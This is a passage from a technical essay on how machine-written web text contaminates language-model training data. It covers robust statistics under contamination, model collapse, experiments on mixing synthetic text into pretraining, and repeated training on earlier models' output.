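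We can set a similar upper limit only if we trust the true positive rate. In the Pew sample, a true positive rate of 30% would give a machine-written share of 31%. Flagged shares alone cannot show whether AI writing has become more common or detectors have become better at catching it. Visokay and colleagues acknowledge this, and their model assumes that the true positive rate on web pages stays fairly close to its value on test sets. Their 95% interval for August 2026, from 22.9% to 24.4%, depends on that assumption.

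### From a share of pages to a share of training tokens

The ε that matters for pretraining is a share of tokens in the final corpus. Let w be the average number of tokens that a machine-written page contributes, divided by the average for a human page. The average includes pages that contribute nothing because a filter removed them, and counts repeated pages each time. A page share of ε then becomes a token share of

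εw/(εw + 1 − ε).

At a page share of 24%, the token share is 39% if w = 2 and 14% if w = 1/2.

Page length probably raises w above 1. Visokay and colleagues estimate that 30% of pages with 300 words or more contained AI text in August 2026, compared with 15% of pages under 150 words. If short, medium and long pages average 100, 225 and 1,000 words, and machine-written pages are as long as human ones within each group, the token share is about 28%. Very long documents could change this a lot, because one human-written book has as many tokens as hundreds of ordinary pages.

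Deduplication and quality filters can raise or lower the machine-written share w. If a publisher generates thousands of slightly different product descriptions, they can get past a filter that looks for exact copies. A quality classifier may favor fluent machine-written text or penalize it as spam.

A corpus also usually combines crawls from many years. With the growth rates above, one that drew equally on all crawls since 2019 would have a page share of only around 6%. Finally, the page share counts an AI-edited page in full, even if a person wrote most of its sentences. A developer who knows the latest crawl's page share exactly could still misjudge ε by several times.

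### Why the data cannot set an upper limit on ε

Robust statisticians usually cannot rely on a detector, because they let Q be any distribution. Suppose the data come from 0.9P + 0.1Q. This mixture also equals 0.8P + 0.2Q′, where Q′ is an equal blend of P and Q, so the same data fit ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.2 equally well. A similar blend works for any larger ε, so no amount of data can rule out the larger values.

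The data can sometimes set a lower limit on ε. If we know that P is Gaussian with variance 1, and a tenth of the sample lies 20 standard deviations from the rest, ε must be about 0.1 or more. Contaminated data can show that ε is large but never that it is small. Detectors without a reliable true positive rate have the same limitation.

We can estimate P well without knowing ε, because neither the median nor the best high-dimensional estimators need it as an input. But without ε we cannot work out how large the error is.

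Not knowing ε, the contaminated fraction of the data, is a problem for confidence intervals. A 95% confidence interval is a range, computed from the data, that contains the true value with probability at least 95%. If ε is known, we can add a margin for noise and contamination on each side of the median. If ε is unknown, the interval must be valid for every ε up to some maximum and for every contaminating distribution Q. Always using the margin for the maximum ε gives a valid interval, but it is as wide for clean data as for heavily contaminated data. An adaptive interval is also valid in all these cases, and it gets shorter when there is less contamination.

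*Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example of how contamination can widen a confidence interval. If ε, the contaminated share, may be as large as 0.1 and 10% of the documents in a sample mention a price, the true share could be 10%, or it could be 0% with every mention coming from contamination. The interval must include both values, so it is at least ten percentage points wide even with unlimited data.

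The problem disappears if no document mentions a price. Huber contamination only adds documents, so it cannot hide a feature that many clean documents have. Cho and colleagues show that the interval from 0 to 4 log(2/α)/n is valid as long as ε is below 1/2, where 1 − α is the required probability. For 10,000 documents and 95% confidence, the interval runs from 0% to 0.15%. Not knowing ε therefore does much less harm when a feature is very rare or when nearly every document has it.

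### The price of uncertainty with Gaussian data

The outlook is a little better when the clean data are Gaussian. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied the mean of a Gaussian with variance 1 when ε may be anything up to 5%. Ignoring constant factors, they proved that the shortest possible adaptive interval has length

1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε).

When ε is known, the length is of order 1/√n + ε. For a billion clean points (ε = 0), the formulas give 0.22 if ε is unknown and 0.00003 if it is known. Halving the 0.22 would take 10³⁶ points.

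Clean data pay this price because the statistician does not know that they are clean. Take a billion clean values with mean 0, and ask whether the true mean could be some small r, with 5% contamination making the sample look as if its mean were 0. Write φ for the standard Gaussian density. The contamination would need the density

20φ(x) − 19φ(x − r),

which cannot be negative. So φ(x − r)/φ(x), which is approximately e^(rx), must be at most 20/19. For positive r this condition fails far enough to the right. However, the failure can only give the contamination away if the sample has enough points out there.

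At r = 0.009 the condition holds up to x = 5.7. Only about six of a billion clean values lie beyond that point, and the two explanations differ by only about 0.01 in the number of values they predict there. The statistician therefore cannot rule out a mean of 0.009 or, by symmetry, −0.009. Any valid interval must usually contain both, so it must usually be at least 0.018 long. The ordinary 95% interval for clean data is 0.00012 long, about 145 times shorter.

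The largest of n Gaussian values is typically near √(2 log n). The largest shift that contamination can hide is therefore roughly 0.05/√(2 log n), which is the source of the 1/√log n term. More data helps only because a larger sample reaches slightly further into the tail.

Luo and Gao build their interval from the tails of the sample. For the lower limit, they find the point with a chosen small fraction of the sample below it and add t, the distance from the mean at which a Gaussian tail of about that size should begin. Contamination far to the left can make this estimate of the mean much too low, but the estimate is very unlikely to exceed the true mean by more than 2/t, so subtracting 2/t gives a safe lower limit. They repeat this for many values of t and keep the highest lower limit, then use the right tail in the same way to get the upper limit. When ε is small, t can be large without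 contamination dominating the tail, so the interval is shorter.

The formula shows that adaptation is possible, but its constants are too large for it to be useful at realistic sample sizes. On a billion clean points, it gives an interval about 0.68 long. A statistician who assumed the maximum of 5% and put the corresponding margin around the median would get one about 0.13 long.

For distributions with heavier tails, adaptation can be impossible. A Laplace distribution has a density proportional to e^(−|x − θ|), where θ is its center. Moving the center by r changes the density at any point by a factor of at most e^r. So 5% contamination can completely hide any shift up to log(20/19) ≈ 0.051, and the interval is at least 0.10 long however large the sample. Luo and Gao conclude that assuming the maximum contamination is the best strategy in such cases, up to a constant factor.

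The Gaussian result is thus a fragile basis for judging text. Many measurements of a corpus are shares of documents with some feature, for which the interval generally does not shrink to zero. Repeated measurements within each document can help. Cho and colleagues consider m independent yes-or-no observations per data point, such as whether each of m sentences mentions a price. For a share p that is not close to 0 or 1, the optimal length is of order

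√(p(1 − p)/m) × (1/√log n + 1/√log(1/ε)) + 1/m.

With p = 0.3, m = 100 and a billion clean documents, this is about 0.02, ignoring constants. But sentences in the same document are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Many dimensions and a computational barrier

In October 2026, Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the theory to Gaussian data in d dimensions. In place of an interval, the statistician reports a region that should contain the true mean. Its smallest possible diameter, again up to constants, is

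1/√log(n/d) + 1/√log(1/ε).

For a billion clean points in 10,000 dimensions, this is 0.29, compared with √(d/n) ≈ 0.003 when ε is known to be zero. The procedure that reaches the optimal diameter projects the data onto every possible direction, computes an adaptive limit in each, and keeps the means that satisfy every limit. No computer could run it in high dimensions.

They also give evidence that every fast method faces a barrier. To produce a region of diameter 1/√m, a statistical query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes about d^m samples, up to a constant factor in the exponent. Estimating the mean does not face this barrier.

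Their algorithm nearly matches the limit. It starts from a robust estimate of the mean and searches for weights on the data that make all moments up to degree m agree with those of a Gaussian centered there. The resulting region has the optimal diameter plus a term of order 1/√m. Ignoring constants, reducing that term to 0.5 requires m = 4, and in d = 10,000 dimensions, d⁴ is already 10¹⁶ samples. That is about a million times the number of documents left in *Olmo 3*'s data after deduplication.

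### When the outliers are only shifted

These results all allow for the worst possible Q, but machine-written pages have their own regularities. Dolezal and colleagues, for example, found that the average similarity in meaning between two AI-generated or AI-assisted websites was 33% higher than between two other websites. A statistician who can justify a narrower assumption about Q may be able to report a much shorter interval.

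One such assumption is Efron's two-groups model. Outliers may have any mean, but they carry the same Gaussian noise as the clean data. This suits experiments in which some samples come from the wrong source but the same instrument measures all of them. Wang, Chai and Gao (2026), in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, found that if the noise variance σ² is known, the best adaptive interval has a length of order

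σ(n^(−1/4) + √ε/√log(enε²)),

where e ≈ 2.718 and the logarithm counts as 1 whenever it is smaller. For a billion clean points with σ = 1, this is 0.006 instead of 0.22. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time. Knowing ε would still help a great deal, since the length would then be of order 0.00003.

The exponent −1/4 comes from how precisely we can measure variance. Suppose the clean mean is r, and outliers making up 5% of the data have mean −19r, so that the overall mean is zero. Huber's model allows outliers with any distribution, including the one that best hides the shift, but here they must have the same Gaussian noise as the clean data, so the gap between the two means raises the total variance by 19r². We can measure a variance from n points to within about √(2/n), so a shift is hard to detect only while r² is below roughly 1/√n, and r below roughly n^(−1/4). With a billion points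 and 5% outliers, shifts below about 0.0015 are hard to detect.

If the variance σ² is unknown, a slightly smaller value can hide the extra spread. Wang and colleagues prove that no adaptive interval can then be shorter than order σn^(−1/8), which is about 0.075σ at a billion points.

A statistician has to choose between Huber's and Efron's models before computing the interval. Wang and colleagues show that an interval valid for every Q in Huber's model cannot be as short as one that assumes Efron's model, even when the data follow Efron's model. The shorter interval is valid only if the outliers have the assumed form, so the evidence for that form has to come from knowledge of how the contamination arose.

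## Machine-written text as a special kind of contamination

The language models that write web pages learned by imitating human writing, so machine-written text should resemble human text much more closely than Huber's arbitrary Q has to. The effect of this resemblance is easiest to work out for a single round of training, in which fixed earlier models wrote the machine text and a new model trains once on the mixture, though repeated rounds can do more damage.

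### Why the worst case overstates the harm

Let τ be the total variation distance between P and Q. Subtracting P from the mixture M = (1 − ε)P + εQ gives

M − P = ε(Q − P),

so the distance between M and P is exactly ετ. It reaches the worst-case value of ε only if P and Q do not overlap at all.

Suppose ε is 0.35, roughly the share that Dolezal and colleagues found among new websites. If τ = 0.1, the mixture is only 0.035 from P, so the share of any kind of document changes by at most 3.5 percentage points. If τ = 0.9, the distance is 0.315, close to the worst case of 0.35.

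The same holds for estimating a mean. Two Gaussians with variance 1 are at distance 0.1 when their means are 0.25 apart, and at distance 0.9 when their means are 3.3 apart. If 35% of the data comes from the second Gaussian, the median is off by 0.09 in the first case and by 0.73 in the second. The largest error any Q can cause is 0.74.

The realistic value of τ depends on whether we compare single tokens or whole documents. Suppose a word makes up one token in 1,000 in human text and three in 1,000 in machine text. For single tokens, that is a distance of 0.002. But if the tokens are independent, the distributions of the word's count in a 1,000-token document are 0.54 apart, and human and machine documents differ in many other words too.

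Detectors provide direct evidence about τ for whole documents. If a detector flags a fraction s of machine-written documents and a fraction a of human-written ones, τ must be at least s − a. Open Pangram flags 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts and 1% of human-written ones, so τ is about 0.7 or more for fully AI-generated English text.

However, total variation distance counts harmless differences as well as harmful ones. If every machine-written page contained a dash that people never use, τ would be 1 even if the pages were otherwise perfect. A model trained on them would overuse the dash but learn nothing false. So ετ limits how far contamination can move a model but does not measure how much damage it does.

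Machine text can also leave out some kinds of document. Each kind still keeps at least a fraction 1 − ε of its clean frequency, so a single round of contamination can make rare material rarer but cannot erase it from the data.

### Structure that removes the error floor

A model that fits the mixture has a bias of ετ no matter how much data it is trained on. Reducing this bias requires some information about Q.

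The easiest case is when Q is known. If 36% of all documents mention a price, ε is 0.1, and 90% of machine-written documents mention one, the share of clean documents that mention one must be (0.36 − 0.09)/0.9 = 30%. A developer could estimate such rates by generating text with popular models, but would have to guess which prompts people had used.

Knowing only the shape of the contamination can also be enough. In the mean-shift model, outliers are shifted copies of clean data. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Mean Estimation with Mean-Shift Contamination*, define it for any base distribution D with mean zero:

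- With probability 1 − ε, a data point is μ + y, where y comes from D and μ is the mean we want to know.
- With probability ε, it is z + y, where y again comes from D and an adversary chooses the distribution of z.

Efron's two-groups model is the Gaussian case. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the sample grows. No estimator of the mean is consistent in Huber's model when ε is constant, but in the mean-shift model a consistent estimator often exists for any ε below 1/2.

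This works because every data point, clean or not, is a location plus a draw from D, and more than half of the locations are exactly μ. With unlimited data, we could remove the blur that D adds and see a spike at μ. The tool for this is the characteristic function φ(ω), the average of e^(2πiωx) over a distribution. When we add independent quantities, their characteristic functions multiply, so

φ_data(ω) = φ_D(ω) × φ_locations(ω).

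The algorithm estimates the left side from the sample and divides it by φ_D(ω), which must be known, to estimate φ_locations(ω). It then tests candidate means. For the correct mean m, φ_locations(ω) lies within 2ε of e^(2πiωm) at every frequency ω, so the algorithm can rule out a wrong candidate by finding a frequency where the gap is larger.

The division fails wherever φ_D(ω) is zero, which gives the condition on D. To hide an error of size r in one dimension, the adversary can disguise the mismatch at every frequency ω for which rω is within ε of a whole number. D's characteristic function must therefore be nonzero at some other frequency. For each error size of r or more, |φ_D| has a largest value over the frequencies where the adversary can't disguise the mismatch, and δ is the smallest of these values. Under mild conditions, about d/δ² samples, times a factor that depends on ε, are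 enough in d dimensions. Even in one dimension, every method needs a number of samples that is at least some fixed power of 1/δ.

The smoother D is, the faster its characteristic function shrinks at high frequencies, and the more data we need. The table gives the known upper bounds in one dimension. The bounds omit logarithmic factors and constants, including one in the Gaussian's exponent.

| Base distribution | Samples for error r | r = 0.1, ε = 0.35 | r = 0.01, ε = 0.35 |
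|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 1/r | 10 | 100 |
| Laplace | ε²/r⁴ | 1,200 | 12 million |
| Gaussian | e^((ε/r)²) | 210,000 | 10⁵³² |

*Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms* (2026) finds the same contrast in a closely related model, where polynomially many samples are enough for Laplace data but Gaussian data require exponentially many.

The error floor returns for some distributions, such as the one with density proportional to (sin(πx)/(πx))². Its characteristic function is zero at every frequency of 1 or more, so an adversary can hide errors of up to roughly ε, however large the sample is.

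For one-dimensional Gaussian data, *Optimal estimation of the null distribution in large-scale inference* gives the best possible rate up to constants. Consistent estimation requires the clean points to outnumber the outliers by much more than √n. At ε = 0.35 the error is of order

σ/√log(e(1 − 2ε)²n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Ignoring constants, that is 0.23σ for a billion points and 0.20σ for a trillion. In theory the floor is gone, but a thousand times more data barely reduces the error.

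In many dimensions, the earlier methods that could reach any desired accuracy had to search exponentially many directions. Diakonikolas, Iakovidis and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination*, gave the first efficient algorithm for Gaussian data. It starts from a rough estimate of the mean and gives distant points exponentially small weights, so that extreme outliers have little effect. It then keeps the directions in which the weighted data vary more than clean noise would, and discards the other directions. Repeating this reduces the problem to about 1/r² dimensions, few enough for an exhaustive search. The algorithm does not need to know ε. It needs roughly d/r² + 2^(O(1/r²)) samples, which grows only linearly with the number of dimensions d but still exponentially with 1/r².

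### Whether model output is a shifted copy

Rephrased text fits the mean-shift model best. A chatbot that rewrites an article keeps its subject and changes its style. If we represent documents as lists of numbers, the rewrites might look like the originals shifted in a "style" direction. Different chatbots could shift them in different directions, and the model would still apply because it allows any mixture of shifts.

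The narrow range of machine-written text is a bigger problem. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used the language model Llama-3-8B to measure the perplexity of human and synthetic documents. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so predictable text has a low perplexity. The perplexity of human documents ranged from 1 to over 100, while that of synthetic documents mostly stayed below 14.

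Shifting a distribution cannot make it narrower, and mixing several shifts makes it wider. The mean-shift model therefore allows outliers that are more spread out than the clean data but not outliers that are more concentrated. Machine-written text is more concentrated on this measure, so the mean-shift model does not allow for it.

The method also needs the characteristic function of D, which nobody knows for human writing. Even if its assumptions all held, it would estimate a mean rather than train a language model.

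### Strong model collapse

In *Strong Model Collapse* (2024), Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues studied linear regression and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their setting, real and synthetic inputs x follow the same Gaussian distribution. Real labels are x·w₁ plus noise, and synthetic labels are x·w₂ plus noise. The paper measures the quality of the synthetic data by c², the average squared difference between the labels the two rules give the same input. The learner fits a single linear rule to all the data, and its test error measures only how far its predictions are from those of the real rule.

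Suppose the inputs vary equally in all d directions, the noise has variance σ², and there are many more examples than dimensions. The test error is then about

σ²d/n + ε²c².

The first term is sampling noise. The second does not shrink as n grows, so any fixed share of imperfect synthetic data eventually stops the error from falling. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse. With d = 1,000 and σ² = c² = 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, which exceeds the sampling noise only beyond about ten million examples. A share of 35% adds 0.12, which exceeds the sampling noise at about 8,000 examples.

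The extra term is the bias ετ in another form. With unlimited data, the best single rule is the average (1 − ε)w₁ + εw₂. It differs from the real rule, w₁, by ε(w₂ − w₁), and squaring the resulting error in the labels gives ε²c².

This error floor comes from the learner, not from the data. The synthetic examples follow their own linear rule, so with enough data, a method that fitted two rules at once could find both and keep the one that most examples follow. A large language model can also represent more than one source, and the opening of a document often indicates which source it came from, while an input in the regression does not.

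Dohmatob and colleagues also studied the effect of model size, using a simplified neural network that learns only its last layer. When the synthetic data differed significantly from the real data, it generally added more error in larger models. Past the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model has as many features as there are training examples, larger models could instead reduce the added error but not remove it.

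They then trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on simple children's stories and used it to write new stories from the same prompts. Mixing these into the training data slowed the fall in loss. The researchers expect that with more data, the loss would eventually plateau or improve much more slowly. They tested model size with synthetic stories alone, using models of 124, 166 and 204 million parameters. The larger models did better below 10 billion training tokens and worse above 30 billion. This agrees with the theory, but it is only weak evidence about mixtures that are mostly human text.

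### What reweighting can do

A developer who knows which examples are synthetic can give them less weight. Let α be the weight of the average synthetic loss and 1 − α the weight of the average real loss, with n₁ real and n₂ synthetic examples. In the regression above, the error is then approximately

α²c² + σ²d((1 − α)²/n₁ + α²/n₂).

Suppose d = 1,000, σ² = 1 and c² = 0.1, with 10,000 real examples and a million synthetic ones. Using only the real data gives an error of about 0.1. The best weight on the synthetic data is about 0.5, which roughly halves the error. With a million real examples, the best weight falls to 0.01 and reduces the error by only about 1%.

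Reweighting therefore helps when real data is scarce. Dohmatob and colleagues point out that any fixed weight above zero on machine text leaves a lasting error, so the best weight goes to zero as real data accumulates. To weight unlabelled machine text in a web crawl, the developer would also need a detector.

### Pretraining on natural and synthetic text

The largest of these experiments contradicts the regression result for one kind of synthetic text and partly supports it for another. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* covers more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 200 billion tokens. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral produced the synthetic text, either by rephrasing crawled pages or by writing textbook chapters from keywords and outlines. The researchers measured the models' loss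 on Wikipedia articles and on 14 kinds of English text from the Pile, a curated collection.

The best share of pages rephrased in a clear, Wikipedia-like style was about 30% at every scale tested. Textbook chapters did worse, and training on them alone gave a notably higher loss than training on natural text. A mix with 67% textbooks also gave a higher loss than natural text, while a mix with 33% gave a lower loss only after about 20 billion tokens. For small models and budgets, the best share of textbooks was often below 5%.

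The researchers also fitted curves to estimate the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size. Every mixture had a lower estimated loss than natural text alone, whereas the regression theory predicts a higher one. These estimates extrapolate far beyond the trained models, so they are weaker evidence than the measured losses.

The disagreement may come from the regression's assumption that real training examples and test examples follow the same distribution. In this experiment, the natural text was raw web pages and the tests were curated, so neither the natural nor the synthetic text came from the tested distribution. Adding clean, well-organized prose could bring the mixture closer to the tests. The raw crawl's word frequencies were closer to those of the tests than the synthetic text's were, which counts against this explanation, but word frequencies capture only a small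 part of what a model learns.

Zhu and colleagues found that synthetic text harmed the model at nearly every share they tested. They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on 50 billion tokens, mixing human text from the curated corpus Dolma with Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, stories and articles generated by the model Mixtral. As the synthetic share increased, perplexity on Wikipedia rose from 24.3 with human text alone to 25.9, 27.6 and 30.7 in three mixtures, and to 46.1 with synthetic text alone. By far the largest rise came when human text was removed entirely, so even a minority of human text prevented most of the damage. In two of the 22 kinds of text they tested, the smallest synthetic share slightly lowered perplexity.

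Selecting the synthetic documents most similar to human writing did not repair the synthetic text, probably because the rare material was missing altogether. The researchers instead edited human documents, replacing only tokens that a language model already gave a probability of at least 99%. This keeps τ small, and it modestly improved average scores in several later tests.

The type of synthetic text explains much of the contrast between the two studies. A rephrased page keeps the facts and unusual subjects of a real one, while a chapter written from a few keywords contains mostly what is probable under the model that generated it. The human-written text used for comparison also matters, because raw web pages are easier to improve on than a curated corpus.

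*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* compared models by benchmark scores instead of loss. Its main experiments trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. About half of those tokens came from web pages that a small model had rewritten as math problems, tables, tutorials or lists of questions and answers. For all four formats, models scored higher when the rewritten text was mixed with natural text than when it was used alone. Mixes with 10% to 90% synthetic text all gave better scores than the best natural corpus, which reached 13.8. Mixes with 60% to 80% did best, at 16.8.

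These best shares are much higher than the 30% found by measuring loss. Many benchmarks consist of questions about facts or short passages, and the rewritten pages have a similar form. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the model trained with tables scored 7.7 and the one trained on natural text scored 9.3. A mixture can therefore improve the average score while making the model worse at something models learn from ordinary web pages.

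Diversity in the generated text mattered more than how well the generator followed instructions. When asked for math problems, Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word. SmolLM2 often left its solutions incomplete but varied its openings much more, and models trained on its text scored higher. This suggests that a contaminating distribution Q concentrated on a few patterns is worse than one with scattered mistakes, much as outliers harm a mean more when they all lie in the same direction.

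At a larger scale, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) tested mixtures in pretraining runs on the order of a trillion tokens. The best synthetic share was about 12.5% for a model with 3 billion parameters and 25% for one with 6 billion, though 25% was the highest share tested at that size, so the optimum could be higher. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* found the opposite trend, in which high synthetic shares hurt larger models more. One possible reason for the difference is that the trillion-token runs repeated their natural text, so synthetic text partly replaced repetition.

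| Experiment | Parameters and tokens | Synthetic text | Best share | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 200 million to 1 billion; up to 50 billion tokens | Rephrased web pages | About 30% | Loss |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 200 million to 1 billion; up to 50 billion tokens | New textbook chapters | Often below 5% at small scale, higher at large scale | Loss |
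| Zhu and colleagues | 124 million; 50 billion tokens | New textbooks, stories and articles | None | Perplexity |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | 1.2 billion; 21 billion tokens | Restructured web pages | 60% to 80% | Benchmarks |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 3 billion; about a trillion tokens | Generated documents | 12.5% | Mostly benchmarks |
| *Continually self-improving AI* | 6 billion; about a trillion tokens | Generated documents | 25% | Mostly benchmarks |

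No single share is best in general. *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani et al., 2026) likewise found that the ranking of methods for improving training text changes with scale and resources.

### Text that leaked onto the web

Developers made or chose all of this synthetic text for training. They controlled the prompts and the source pages, and they knew which documents were synthetic. They have none of these advantages when machine-written text reaches a corpus through a crawl, and they cannot see the prompts or what share of the corpus is machine-written.

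Machine-written text also differs in where it comes from. Visokay and colleagues found that about four fifths of the increase in AI-generated and AI-edited pages came from peripheral sites, which have few links to well-connected ones. A rewritten version of a carefully selected page therefore does not represent pages from these sites well.

However, their estimate of 24% includes pages that a person wrote and a model only edited. If half of the 24% are edited pages whose distribution is at distance 0.1 from P, and the other half are fully generated pages whose distribution is at distance 0.9, then the mixture is at most 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 0.9 = 0.12 from P, half the worst-case value.

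Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a large filtered web corpus released in 2024, provides a rough test of how machine-written text in web crawls affects training. The developers trained two models on each Common Crawl snapshot, 192 in total, each with 1.8 billion parameters and 27 billion tokens of training data. They also counted words and phrases typical of ChatGPT, such as "delve" and "as a large language model". These became much more common in snapshots after early 2023, yet models trained on the newest snapshots did well on benchmarks.

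This is reassuring only about low levels of contamination. The newest of these snapshots dates from early 2024, and Bestvater and colleagues flagged 3.8% of .com pages from that period. Even with no overlap between human and machine text, a true share of 5% could move the data distribution by at most 0.05. Snapshots also differ in many other ways, and Hugging Face could not explain why some older ones did much worse than others. It also warned that the result might not hold for much larger training runs. A more informative test would take pages from one recent crawl and vary only the share that a detector flags, keeping the subjects and the number of tokens the same.

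## Repeated training on a corpus that includes earlier models' output

Models trained on web text generate new web pages, and later models train on those pages. The contaminating distribution Q then comes from the learner's own earlier estimates of P. One model's errors enter the next model's training data, but if the models improve, the contaminating text improves too. Whether errors build up or fade depends mainly on whether developers keep the old data and on how much new human text arrives.

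### Three regimes

The harshest regime is replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that such models gradually lose the rare material in the original data, and called this model collapse.

When we fit a Gaussian's mean and variance to n points, draw n new points from the fit, discard the old ones, and repeat, each round adds its own sampling error to the errors it inherits. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, proved for a broad family of statistical models that the variance of the estimate after G rounds is G times its variance after the first. After 100 rounds with 10,000 points each, the estimate is only as accurate as one from 100 points drawn from the original distribution.

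The fitted variance also tends to shrink toward zero. Each round multiplies it by a random factor that averages 1, but a 50% fall followed by a 50% rise leaves only 75% of the original variance. Ott (2025), in *Context Collapse*, proved that this collapse is certain in this Gaussian setting unless the amount of data grows fast enough or the old data is kept.

In the regime of accumulation without fresh human text, the corpus keeps the original human sample and adds the latest model's output in every round. That output is centered on the current estimate, so it cannot pull the estimate back toward the truth. It only adds noise. The data from round g make up 1/g of the corpus at that point, so they add 1/g² times the variance of the first round. The total can never exceed

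1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6 ≈ 1.645

times the original variance. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found this limit for linear regression, and Dey and Donoho extended it to logistic regression and many other standard models. The final estimate is as accurate as one from 61% of the original data, even when human text has become a tiny part of the corpus.

The machine text has still only done harm. *From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) gives a general reason. If a model's output depends on the clean distribution only through its training data, and we know how it depends on that data, then for any estimate based on the output, there is one based on the training data that does at least as well under every convex loss.

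Accumulation with fresh human text is the regime closest to the real web. Each round adds new human-written and machine-written pages, and the corpus keeps both. Three papers from 2026 analyze this regime or a similar one.

### The running mean with a constant machine share

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, begin with the simplest case, in which the learner estimates a mean μ by averaging everything seen so far. All data in the first round are human. In every later round a share ε comes from a distribution centered on the previous estimate, Y_{t−1}, and the rest is human. The average of round t is therefore

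X_t = εY_{t−1} + (1 − ε)μ + U_t,

where U_t is sampling noise with mean zero and variance σ². The new estimate gives weight (t − 1)/t to the old estimate and 1/t to X_t. Subtracting μ from both sides gives

Y_t − μ = ((t − 1 + ε)/t)(Y_{t−1} − μ) + U_t/t.

The noise is independent of the old estimate, so the variances add:

V_t = ((t − 1 + ε)/t)² V_{t−1} + σ²/t².

With ε = 0 this gives the usual σ²/t. With ε = 1 the factor in front of V_{t−1} is 1, so nothing reduces old errors, and the sum of the 1/t² terms is π²/6 again.

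For values in between, we can follow the noise from a single round k. It enters the estimate with weight 1/k. Each later round s multiplies it by 1 − (1 − ε)/s, and by round t these factors have shrunk it by about (k/t)^(1 − ε). Squaring and adding over all rounds gives approximately

V_t ≈ σ² t^(−2(1 − ε)) Σ k^(−2ε).

If ε is below 1/2, the sum grows like t^(1 − 2ε), and the variance falls as 1/t, as it does with clean data. If ε is above 1/2, the sum approaches a fixed number, and the variance falls only as t^(−2(1 − ε)). Most of the remaining error then comes from the earliest rounds, because later models reproduce it. At exactly 1/2, the recursion gives (log t)/t, slightly slower than the 1/t that Amin and colleagues state.

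The next table gives the standard error after 100 rounds, in units of σ. The last column assumes that human and machine data vary equally within a round and that the learner can pick out all the human data and average only that.

| ε | Standard error falls as | After 100 rounds | Using only the human data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | t^(−0.5) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | t^(−0.5) | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | t^(−0.5), times √log t | 0.24 | 0.14 |
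| 0.75 | t^(−0.25) | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 0.90 | t^(−0.1) | 0.88 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Does not fall | 1.28 | 1.00 |

At ε = 0.75, the rate t^(−0.25) gives an error of 0.32 at t = 100, compared with 0.1 for clean data. The exact error is higher, at 0.52, because of a constant factor. After 100 rounds, the learner's estimate of the mean is about as accurate as it would be after four clean rounds. Halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds at ε = 0.75 and about 1,000 times as many at ε = 0.9, compared with four times as many for clean data.

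The estimate converges to the truth for every ε below 1. A learner who knows when each batch was collected can do better than a plain average. Amin and colleagues prove that giving the all-human first round a weight of 1 and every later round a weight of 1 − ε produces a lower variance than the plain average when ε is close enough to 1. At ε = 0.9, these weights reduce the standard error after 100 rounds from 0.88 to 0.83. This modestly supports giving extra weight to web archives from before 2022. The best weights are still unknown.

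### Why ERM can fail when most labels come from models

Classification errors can become permanent. In a setup studied by Amin and colleagues, the learner receives n new examples per round. The previous classifier labels each one with probability ε, and otherwise the example gets its true label. The learner adds these examples to its data and applies empirical risk minimization, choosing the classifier with the fewest errors on the whole dataset.

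Suppose a rare kind of example has probability 1/n. When n is large, it is missing from the first, all-human round with probability about 37%, and the first classifier then has to guess its label. If the guess is wrong, each later occurrence gets the wrong label from the previous classifier with probability ε and the right label with probability 1 − ε. The number of wrong labels minus the number of right ones is therefore a random walk that starts at zero and goes up by one with probability ε and down by one with probability 1 − ε. ERM picks whichever label is in the majority.

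For ε up to 1/2, this walk is certain to fall below zero eventually. The classifier then corrects itself, and its own output also carries the right label from then on. For ε above 1/2, the walk has probability 2ε − 1 of never returning to zero, which is one half at ε = 0.75. If it never returns, the classifier stays wrong about this example however much human data arrives.

The proved damage is small because the error affects only a 1/n share of examples. But a web corpus contains a very large number of rare facts, and each could become fixed at a wrong value in this way.

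The failure depends on the majority vote. If the model instead gave each label as often as it had appeared in the data, its output would behave like the running mean, and the share of wrong labels would slowly fall to zero. A chatbot that nearly always gives its most likely answer is closer to the majority vote.

### Learning from disagreements

Amin and colleagues also found an algorithm that works for every ε below 1. The algorithm compares each label with the prediction of the previous classifier, which the learner still has. If the two differ, the classifier cannot have produced the label, so the label must be true and the prediction wrong. If they agree, the label may be true or copied from the classifier, so the algorithm keeps the example without its label.

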